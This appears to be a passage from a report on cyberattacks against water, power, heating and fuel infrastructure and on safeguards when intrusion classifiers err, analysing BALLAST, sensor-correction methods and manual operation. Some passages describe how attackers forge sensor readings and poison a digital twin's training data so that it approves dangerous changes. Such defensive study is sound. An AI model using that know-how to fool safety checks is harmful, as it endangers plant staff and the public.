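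A town loses water only when its pumps are out of action for longer than its stored water lasts. A rough measure of the lost service is

person-hours without service = people served × max(0, outage − reserve)

The outage ends when staff repair the control system or start running the equipment by hand, whichever comes first. The reserve is the amount in storage divided by the rate at which customers use it.

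Suppose a town of 3,000 people uses 50 cubic metres of water an hour and has 600 cubic metres in its water tower, enough for 12 hours. The table shows what happens if an attacker stops the pumps and repairing the control system takes 20 hours.

| Situation | Outage (hours) | Reserve (hours) | Person-hours without water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff wait for the repair | 20 | 12 | 24,000 |
| Staff start the pumps by hand after 4 hours | 4 | 12 | 0 |
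| Staff wait, and worried residents double their use | 20 | 6 | 42,000 |

In the second row, the attack costs the utility overtime and repairs, but no customer notices it. In the third, residents hear about the attack and fill their bathtubs, which empties the tower in half the time, so public alarm can cause part of the shortage that people fear. The formula leaves out some of the harm, because pressure can fall in the higher parts of a town before the tower is empty, and an hour without water harms a hospital more than a house.

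Running a utility by hand also ties up staff, because someone has to visit each site to read gauges and switch pumps. A small utility may have only a few staff, so if a second problem comes up in the meantime, nobody may be free to deal with it.

### Settings that changed without anyone noticing

Later in July, shortly after the lockouts, attackers quietly altered the settings of a different type of industrial controller. The public did not learn of these attacks until December, when the industrial security company Dragos published its research. NPR reports that the attackers used new malware, which Dragos named TURNTAG, and that the July attacks together hit thousands of devices in more than two dozen countries. The targets included water utilities, oil and gas companies, and manufacturers.

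According to Ryan Pearson of Dragos, the attackers tried to disable alarms and push equipment towards its limits, but had little understanding of the processes involved. Dragos considers the malware unsophisticated. It also says these attacks were harder to detect than the lockouts, because an operator had to know the previous settings and happen to notice that they had changed.

In the water tank example from the earlier sections, a detector that monitors the process could also miss such a change. Suppose an attacker raises the level at which the PLC closes the inlet from 0.8 m to 1.0 m. The sensor still reports the true level, and the valve still follows the PLC's commands. A model that uses those commands therefore predicts the level correctly, and the residual stays small. A simple upper limit based on the highest recorded level would catch the change if that limit was below 1.0 m.

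The tank doesn't overflow, because its rim is at 1.1 m. But if the inlet valve later sticks open and the water rises 6 mm a second, staff have 17 seconds to react instead of 50. An attack like this can reduce a plant's safety margin for months without visible harm, and the eventual accident may look like an ordinary valve failure.

The FBI and EPA report that at least one victim of the July attacks did notice altered PLC programs, finding discrepancies across several of its sites.

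Dragos attributes the changes to a group it calls STRUVITE and does not link the group to any country. The US government has not publicly blamed anyone for the July attacks on the water sector, though NPR reports that most experts consider Iran the most likely culprit.

### A UK power plant stops for four days

A cyberattack reported in August 2026 also shut down a power plant in the United Kingdom for four days. Nozomi Networks' *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap* presents it as an example of the low-effort attacks on small utilities that a few basic defences can prevent. The company sells security monitoring to industrial plants, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

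A small power plant on a national grid can stop for four days without any household losing electricity, because other generators can increase their output within seconds or minutes. The owner still loses income. A 50-megawatt plant that normally ran at full output and sold its electricity for £80 per megawatt-hour would lose about £384,000 of sales in four days (50 × 96 × £80).

An attack on transmission can spread across a region through the grid connection, but the same connection protects customers from the loss of a single plant. A town with an isolated water system isn't affected by its neighbours' failures, but those neighbours may be unable to send it water when its own pumps stop.

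### Ukraine: a short blackout and a long repair

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at their substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also flooded a call centre with phone calls, which made it harder for customers to report the blackout.

Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours. The outage cut at most 1.35 million customer-hours of service (225,000 customers × 6 hours). Repairs took far longer because the attackers had damaged the software in some of the equipment linking the substations to the control centres. Zetter reported in *Wired* that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later.

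Electricity customers have almost no reserve supply, so they lost power as soon as the breakers opened. The outage was short because workers could restore power by hand. If the grid had only remote switches, the control system would have needed repair first, and the blackout could have lasted days.

### Lviv: two days without heat

In January 2024, a cyberattack disrupted the district heating system in Lviv, Ukraine, which pipes hot water from central plants to apartment buildings. More than 600 buildings had no heating for almost two days in freezing weather. The attackers' commands made the heating controllers report inaccurate measurements, and the system malfunctioned. Dragos linked the attack to the FrostyGoop malware, which *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) analyses.

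A heated building has a reserve in its warm walls and floors. If the heating stops, the indoor temperature after t hours is roughly

T(t) = T_out + (T_start − T_out) × e^(−t/c)

where T_out is the outdoor temperature, T_start is the indoor temperature when the heating stops, and c is a constant that is larger for heavy, well-insulated buildings. Suppose it is −5°C outside and 20°C inside, and c is 60 hours. These are illustrative values, not measurements from Lviv.

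| Time without heating | Indoor temperature |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 18°C |
| 12 hours | 15°C |
| 24 hours | 12°C |
| 48 hours | 6°C |

The World Health Organization recommends keeping homes at 18°C or above in cold weather. In this example, a five-hour failure would only cool the building to that limit, but a two-day failure would be dangerous for infants, older people and anyone who is ill. Electric heaters could help if the grid could power thousands of them at once, but residents of wartime Ukraine could not rely on that because Russian strikes had damaged the grid.

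### Colonial Pipeline: the operator stops the fuel

On 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a computer in the company's office network. The company moves fuel from Texas to the New York area and supplies about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. According to its chief executive's testimony to the US Senate, staff shut down the entire pipeline within about an hour and a half of finding the note, to keep the attack from spreading to the control systems. Investigators found no evidence that the intruders had reached those systems.

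Colonial's shutdown was a response to a real intrusion, but it resembled the false alarms described earlier because the process was running normally. Shutting down was a reasonable precaution if the company could not tell how far the intruders had got. CNN reported that people briefed on the matter gave another reason: the attack had disrupted the billing system, and the company was worried about charging customers correctly. If so, the company could have stopped a pipeline that was safe to run.

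The pipeline was out of service for more than five days. It normally carries about 2.5 million barrels a day, so customers missed at least 12.5 million barrels of deliveries. Fuel terminals and filling stations had stocks, but drivers rushed to fill their tanks and thousands of stations ran out. The average US petrol price rose above $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014. American Airlines added refuelling stops to two long-distance routes from Charlotte, North Carolina.

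Colonial also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered about $2.3 million of it. In 2022, the US pipeline regulator proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million, alleging that the company had not planned adequately for restarting the pipeline manually and that this had contributed to the shortages.

### Costs that spread beyond the plant

As these cases show, an attack may leave customers without service, and businesses that depend on that service lose sales. The utility also has to pay for repairs and extra staff, and may pass those costs on to customers. A joint advisory in April 2026, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), reported that earlier attacks on internet-connected control equipment had disrupted operations and, in some cases, caused financial loss.

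The total cost is hard to calculate because some losses are offset by gains elsewhere or later. When the UK plant stopped, other generators could sell more electricity, so the country lost less than the owner did. Fuel buyers who filled their tanks early in May 2021 bought less later. But a factory that loses a day of production for lack of water may never make it up.

Trust is even harder to measure. People drink tap water without testing it, so they rely on the utility to tell them when it is unsafe. An unnecessary boil-water notice can make them less likely to follow the next one, and a late notice can leave them drinking water that makes them ill. The accounts of the July attacks describe uncertainty among residents but do not measure how many stopped trusting their water. Wrongly reporting an intrusion can also damage trust. In Oldsmar, officials told the public about an intrusion that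 the FBI later could not confirm.

Dragos found the evidence of the altered settings by following a social media persona called the American Reckoning, which had released material about the attacks. Such publicity can make people doubt a water supply that is working normally, and attackers may want this effect.

### Did a detector notice?

The table compares what is publicly known about the physical effects with what is known about detection.

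| Attack | People affected | Duration | Physical effect | Detector present? | Did it raise an alarm, and did staff believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US water lockouts, July 2026 | Communities in at least seven states; no confirmed total | Varied by utility | Pressure loss and flooding at some sites | Not public | Not public; operators noticed that they could not log in |
| Altered settings, July 2026 | No confirmed total | Unclear; public after more than four months | Equipment pushed towards its limits; no confirmed damage | Not public | Not public |
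| UK power plant, 2026 | Unclear | Four days | Plant stopped | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to about six hours | Blackout | No sign of continuous monitoring on the control networks | No known alarm; operators saw the attack on their screens |
| Lviv, 2024 | More than 600 apartment buildings | Almost two days | Loss of heating | Not public | Not public |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel users across the US Southeast and East Coast | More than five days | Fuel flow stopped; no damage to the pipeline | Not public for the control systems | No known detector alarm; staff acted on the ransom note |

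The entry for Ukraine comes from a joint analysis by the SANS Institute and the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre. They also found that the intruders had been in the distributors' networks for at least six months. A detector might have given staff plenty of time to act, even though the blackout began within minutes.

US water utilities had a general warning before the July attacks. In April, federal agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were attacking internet-connected PLCs made by Rockwell Automation, and on 22 July they extended the warning to other manufacturers. The attack in Minnesota began four days later. The FBI had seen the lockouts only on two older series of Rockwell PLCs, so the April warning already named the right manufacturer.

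Some utilities may have believed the warning without realizing that it applied to them. CISA noted that many of the connections ran through cellular modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed, and that these modems may be missing from a utility's records and routine security scans. A detector on the main plant network could miss an intruder who came in through such a modem at a remote pumping station, because the traffic might never cross the part of the network it monitors.

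No public account of these attacks attributes physical harm to an attacker fooling a machine-learning detector, and no such case is well documented elsewhere. The attackers in July had little need to fool one. Pearson told NPR that disrupting industrial equipment at scale "now depends on exposure, not skill".

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Plants that have such a detector rarely publish its records after an attack. A fooled detector also leaves no alarm for investigators to find, so they would have to keep the original readings and rerun them through the detector to discover the error. Even the July attack that altered settings might have stayed unknown if the American Reckoning had not posted its material.

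## How can a plant stay safe when its classifier is wrong?

A plant can limit the damage from a wrong verdict by making sure no serious outcome depends on the verdict alone. It needs several safeguards because each covers only some errors. For example, a float switch can stop an overflow that the detector missed, but it can't help when a false alarm cuts off the water.

| Safeguard | Errors it mainly covers | How it can fail |
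|---|---|---|
| Independent safety system or mechanical limit | Missed and late detections | The attacker reaches it too, or the harm stays below its limit |
| Control that tolerates false readings | Missed and late detections | The attacker forges more readings than the design allows for |
| Response matched to the evidence | False alarms | The gentle first steps take too long |
| Physics check on each automatic action | False alarms | The model is out of date or receives false data |
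| Isolation and manual operation | All errors, including mislabelling | Staff cannot run the plant by hand for long enough |

### Safety systems and mechanical limits

A safety instrumented system, such as the float switch with its own valve, can stop an attack that the classifier missed because it reacts to the state of the process, whatever the cause.

A mechanical limit has no software for an intruder to change. For example, an overflow pipe near the rim of a tank carries water away as soon as the level reaches it, but the pipe has to be large enough to carry all the surplus. If the tank's base measures 1.5 square metres and the level rises by 6 mm a second, 9 litres of surplus water enter every second. A pipe that can carry only 2 litres a second would slow the rise to 4.7 mm a second, and the tank would still overflow. Engineers often size such limits for one equipment failure at a time,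 but an attacker can open two inlets at once.

Both kinds of limit prevent overflows and explosions, but a mixture may be spoiled or a pump worn out without triggering either. The limits can also stop production, as the boiler's protection system did in the simulated fertilizer plant.

### Safeguards that fail together

A second safeguard makes a plant much safer only if it fails for different reasons than the first. When a single event disables both, engineers call it a common-cause failure. For example, if the detector and the shut-off valve both use the PLC's level reading, one forged reading defeats both.

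Let c be the share of dangerous attacks that defeat both safeguards at once. For the remaining attacks, let m be the chance that the detector misses the attack or is too late, and s the chance that the safety system fails. If these last two failures are independent, the chance that nothing stops the attack is

c + (1 − c) × m × s

Suppose that, apart from any weakness they share, the classifier misses 10% of attacks (m) and the safety system fails to stop 1% (s). If they share no weakness, 1 attack in 1,000 gets past both. If 5% of attacks defeat both at once through a shared sensor, about 1 in 20 does. A safety system ten times as reliable would barely change that figure, but giving the existing one its own sensor could bring it back towards 1 in 1,000.

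Safeguards can also share a network, a power supply, a maintenance laptop or a password. Hinton reports that 31% of the incidents in the 2026 SANS survey involved compromised credentials that worked on both IT and OT systems. The Triton intruders moved from the refinery's office network to its safety controllers, so a separate safety controller is not enough if an intruder can reach it over the network.

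### Control that tolerates a false reading

The simplest way to tolerate a false reading is to install three sensors and use the middle value. If two sensors report 0.61 m and 0.62 m and an attacker makes the third report 0.20 m, the controller uses 0.61 m. The attacker must falsify a second sensor's reading to move the result outside the range of the genuine readings, which may be easy if all three sensors send their data through the same device.

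A plant with fewer sensors can use the physics of the process instead. Cómbita, Cárdenas and Quijano (2019), in *Mitigating Sensor Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems*, designed a program that estimates the error in a reading and subtracts it before the controller uses the reading. They tested it on a simulation of three connected tanks with two level sensors and two inlet valves.

Water flows between the tanks, so the level in one says something about the level in the others. For each sensor, the program runs an estimator that ignores that sensor and works from the valve commands and the other sensor. If an attacker forges sensor 1, the estimator that ignores it stays accurate, while the estimator that relies on it goes wrong. In simplified form:

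estimated error = (level from the estimator that uses the sensor) − (level from the estimator that ignores it)

corrected reading = reported level − estimated error

If the true level is 0.40 m and the sensor reports 0.30 m, the estimated error is ideally −0.10 m, and the corrected reading is 0.40 m.

Finding the forged sensor is harder because a false reading from one tank disturbs the estimates for both, so a conventional version of the method can flag both sensors and wrongly correct a healthy one. Cómbita and colleagues added two rules to prevent this. The program treats only one sensor as attacked at a time, and it makes a correction only while a separate filter, which uses all the readings, also finds a discrepancy.

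Six of the eight simulated attacks added a gradually introduced error to a reading, and the other two held a reading at a constant value with some noise. The table shows one attack of each kind. Each figure is the gap between the target and the actual level, summed over the whole run, so lower is better.

| | Sensor 1 attacked: tank 1 | Sensor 1 attacked: tank 2 | Sensor 2 attacked: tank 1 | Sensor 2 attacked: tank 2 |
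|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.69 | 2.79 | 3.69 | 2.79 |
| Attack, no response | 6.79 | 2.85 | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Conventional correction | 4.36 | 3.80 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Correction with the new rules | 4.26 | 2.83 | 3.69 | 2.88 |

The new version removed about 82% of the attacked tank's extra error in the first case and 93% in the second. The conventional version did almost as well in that tank, but in the first case it harmed the healthy tank more than the attack had.

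The good results depend on the attacker controlling only one sensor and no valves. If the attacker forged both sensors, neither estimator would have a genuine reading. The program also runs on the same hardware as the controller, which makes it easy to add to an old plant but exposes both to a common-cause failure. An intruder who takes over that hardware can switch off the correction and send false commands.

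### Matching the response to the evidence

A plant can reduce the cost of false alarms by starting with responses that are cheap and easy to undo. By the cost rule from the base-rate example, a response pays when the chance that an alarm is real is greater than

cost of a false response / (cost of a false response + loss prevented)

Suppose the plant in that example, which loses $50 million if it misses an attack, can also cut off remote access for an hour, which costs $2,000 if the alarm is false.

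| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Chance of a real attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Call an operator | $100 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Cut off remote access | $2,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Shut down | $100,000 | 1 in 500 |

An alarm at that plant has a 1 in 527 chance of being real, which also justifies cutting off remote access for an hour but still not a shutdown. If a second, independent sign appears that is ten times as likely during an attack as at other times, the chance rises to about 1 in 54, and a shutdown is justified too. The table assumes that each response prevents the whole loss, but cutting off remote access would not do so if the intruder had already reprogrammed the PLC.

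Whether staff can undo a response matters as much as the immediate harm it causes. They can restore a remote connection in minutes, but if a glass furnace goes cold, the glass sets inside and may ruin the furnace.

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded response against intruders who scan a plant's network. The system slows down a computer that sends more than five suspicious probes in a minute, and blocks it for five minutes if it sends more than ten. The block ends by itself, so a mistake does not last until someone notices it. However, five minutes is too long if the blocked computer controls a tank that can overflow in 50 seconds.

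### Checking each action against the physics

BALLAST's main defence is to change the network addresses of the plant's devices every few minutes, so that an intruder's map of the network soon goes out of date. Each change can delay control messages or cause them to be lost. If a message is delayed or lost while a valve is moving, the valve may stay in the wrong position until the next control cycle, half a second later.

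A learned program decides when to propose a change, but a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the plant, has to approve it. The twin forecasts the tank levels and the water's pH for the next ten seconds. The change goes ahead only if

forecast ± (safety margin + usual forecast error)

stays within the safe range for every variable. One tank has a safe range of 500 to 800 mm. The margin is 30 mm and the allowance for forecast error about 11 mm, so the forecast has to lie between 541 and 759 mm. If the twin refuses, the network keeps its present addresses until the next proposal. A refusal costs some security but leaves the process undisturbed. In training, the twin ended up refusing about 10% of proposals.

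The researchers tested BALLAST and several other address-changing defences on a simulation of the SWaT water plant, in 50 half-hour runs. They counted a safety violation when a level or the pH was outside its range in two consecutive readings, one second apart.

| Defence | Safety violations | Control error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addresses | 0 | 0.042 |
| BALLAST | 0 | 0.048 |
| Changes triggered by an anomaly detector | 1 | 0.120 |
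| Closest earlier design, without a twin | 5 | 0.920 |
| BALLAST without the safety check | 8 | 1.250 |
| Random changes | 18 | 1.850 |

The simulated intruder in the security test only scanned the network, so the defences caused the physical disturbances. With random changes, the control error was 44 times as large as with no defence. BALLAST avoided this but was slightly less secure than the closest earlier design. About 14.8% of the intruder's probes reached a live device under BALLAST, compared with 12.4% under the earlier design and 99.5% with fixed addresses.

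Fifty runs are too few to show that violations are rare enough for a real plant. The upper 95% confidence limit is a 5.8% chance of a violation per run, or nearly three violations a day. The difference between zero and five affected runs is also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), although the difference in control error is clear.

It might work as well to simply check that the plant is currently well within its limits, because an address change disturbs the network for tens of milliseconds, while tank levels change over minutes. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. If it works, a small utility could get most of the benefit without building a digital twin.

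The check also depends on how accurate its model and data are. When the twin's model of a pump was wrong by 10%, there was one violation in 50 runs. When the researchers simulated wear in several components together, there were five violations, as many as in the earlier design without a twin.

An attacker who corrupted 10% of the twin's training records could get it to approve a dangerous change in about 79% of trials. Adding a separate check that the change in water level matched the flow in and out reduced this to 12%. That check would miss an attacker who altered the readings and the command records so that they agreed.

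BALLAST has not yet run on industrial hardware. The researchers cite a study of six commercial network switches, three of which reported changes as complete before they took effect, in one case minutes before. On such equipment, the twin could approve a change that is safe at the scheduled moment but takes effect later, when it is dangerous. The team expects the first results in early 2027 from tests with real PLCs and switches.

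Under the BALLAST proposal, a new plant would start with 14 days in which the system only observes, followed by 14 days with wider margins and less frequent changes. The second stage requires 5,000 changes without a violation. Even a system that passes this demanding test could have a violation rate of about 0.06% per change, which is one violation every three days at BALLAST's normal rate of 22.5 changes an hour.

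The same kind of check could vet a response to an alarm, such as a PLC reset. Suppose the example tank's PLC takes 60 seconds to restart and the inlet valve stays open meanwhile. The level could rise by 0.36 m. With a margin of 0.05 m below the 1.1 m rim, the check would allow a reset only up to a level of 0.69 m. The agent described earlier, which learned when to reset a PLC, had no such rule. The check could still approve a reset that makes the tank overflow if it used the forged level reading that the reset was meant to deal with.

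### Should a plant act without waiting for a person?

The best argument for automatic action is that some processes leave no time for any other response, as in the digital substation and the miniature factory described earlier.

Faster attackers could reduce the time further. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes a November 2026 report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. It cites CISA warnings that attackers are using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers.

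AI can shorten the days or weeks an intruder spends finding a way to the controls, but it does not make a tank fill faster, so the case for automatically blocking suspicious logins is stronger than the case for automatically stopping pumps. The scripts also exploit familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices exposed to the internet, which a plant can fix without automating any response.

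Opponents of automatic action worry about false shutdowns and about software with no record in real plants. BALLAST's comparison supports them, because several defences disturbed a process that nobody was attacking. There is also little experience to draw on. A survey sponsored by two security vendors found that fewer than 8% of industrial companies have a robust deployment of AI of any kind (announced in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment*, 2026).

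Supporters can reply that the defences did harm because nothing checked their actions, and that the violations disappeared when the twin checked them. This is a good answer for address changes in a simulation, but a weaker one for shutdowns and resets, which affect the process directly and for much longer than a few milliseconds.

Plants have also long relied on relays and safety systems, which act automatically on physical measurements and need no security classifier. With them, a plant can respond quickly to danger without letting an uncertain verdict about an intruder stop the process. It makes most sense for a classifier to act automatically when a person would be too slow, the action is easy to undo, and a separate check can block it. The reactor takes hours to become unsafe, so there is usually time to ask an operator. In the substation, a device may have to block a false message by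 itself, but the rule it follows should be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

Official guidance is closer to the cautious side. In their December 2025 principles on AI in OT, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners advise plants to keep a human in the loop. They also warn that models of a process can drift over time and that AI can lead to bypassed safety procedures. The summary in *Joint Guidance*, from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency (NCSC-NZ), lists continuous testing of AI models, oversight, and the inclusion of AI in incident response plans. BALLAST's results with worn equipment support the advice on continuous testing, because a check that was safe when engineers installed it became unsafe as the model and the plant diverged.

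### Isolation and manual operation

When staff cannot trust the classifier or the screens, they can disconnect the control system from outside networks and run the process by hand. This helps with every kind of error because an operator reading a gauge on the tank does not need to know whether a fault or an intruder caused the problem. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in its operational technology security guide, SP 800-82, that plants be able to step down from full automation to emergency operation with more human involvement, and then to manual operation. The Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) likewise ask operators in their CI Fortify guidance to prepare to isolate vital control systems.

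Isolation stops new commands from outside, but it does not remove an intruder's program from a PLC or restore altered settings. It can also disrupt the plant. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that some old systems cannot be isolated without "serious operational problems".

Manual operation requires enough trained staff to cover every shift. Suppose a water utility has four sites that each need someone at all times. With 12-hour shifts, this takes eight people a day. A utility with five trained staff might manage the first night but not the following week.

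In a SANS Institute survey of 696 practitioners, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to the November 2026 coalition report. SANS (2026) had presented the survey a week earlier. Zorz reports that SANS asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control.

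| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fully capable | 15% |
| Partially capable | 34% |
| Did not know | 40% |
| Other answers | 11% |

Nearly half of respondents thought their plant had at least some ability to keep going, and "don't know" was the most common answer, so the 15% figure does not mean that the other 85% of plants would have to stop. Of those who gave another answer, a quarter chose "fully capable". The answers are also individual employees' opinions rather than results of tests at 696 plants.

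In an earlier survey, from 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. The two figures do not show that plants have become less prepared, although the earlier one seems better. A plant can practise such a plan for an afternoon without being able to follow it for two days, and "reduced" operation may still use some automation.

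Senior security executives were more confident in a separate survey. All who answered expected production to continue if the company's IT was fully compromised. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to run temporarily on manual controls. Their question was easier, because losing office IT can leave the central control system working. Hinton notes that SANS did not say how many executives responded.

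Even 48 hours may be too short. Among the ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey, 31% kept a facility or system down for 8 to 30 days, and 11% for one to three months. In Christopher's 2025 survey, 19% of incidents took more than a month to remediate after containment, although a plant may be running again before remediation is finished.

Testing a resilience plan could show whether a plant can last that long, but only 29% of respondents in 2026 tested theirs at least once a year, and 16% had never formally done so. Among organisations that tested every year and included control systems in their continuity plans, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Testing may explain the difference, or better-funded organisations may both test more and recover faster.

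Drills often leave out the people who would have to run the plant. The executives reported that 83% of their drills required enterprise IT security staff to attend, but only 58% required plant managers and frontline operators. In the main survey, 68% said losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk.
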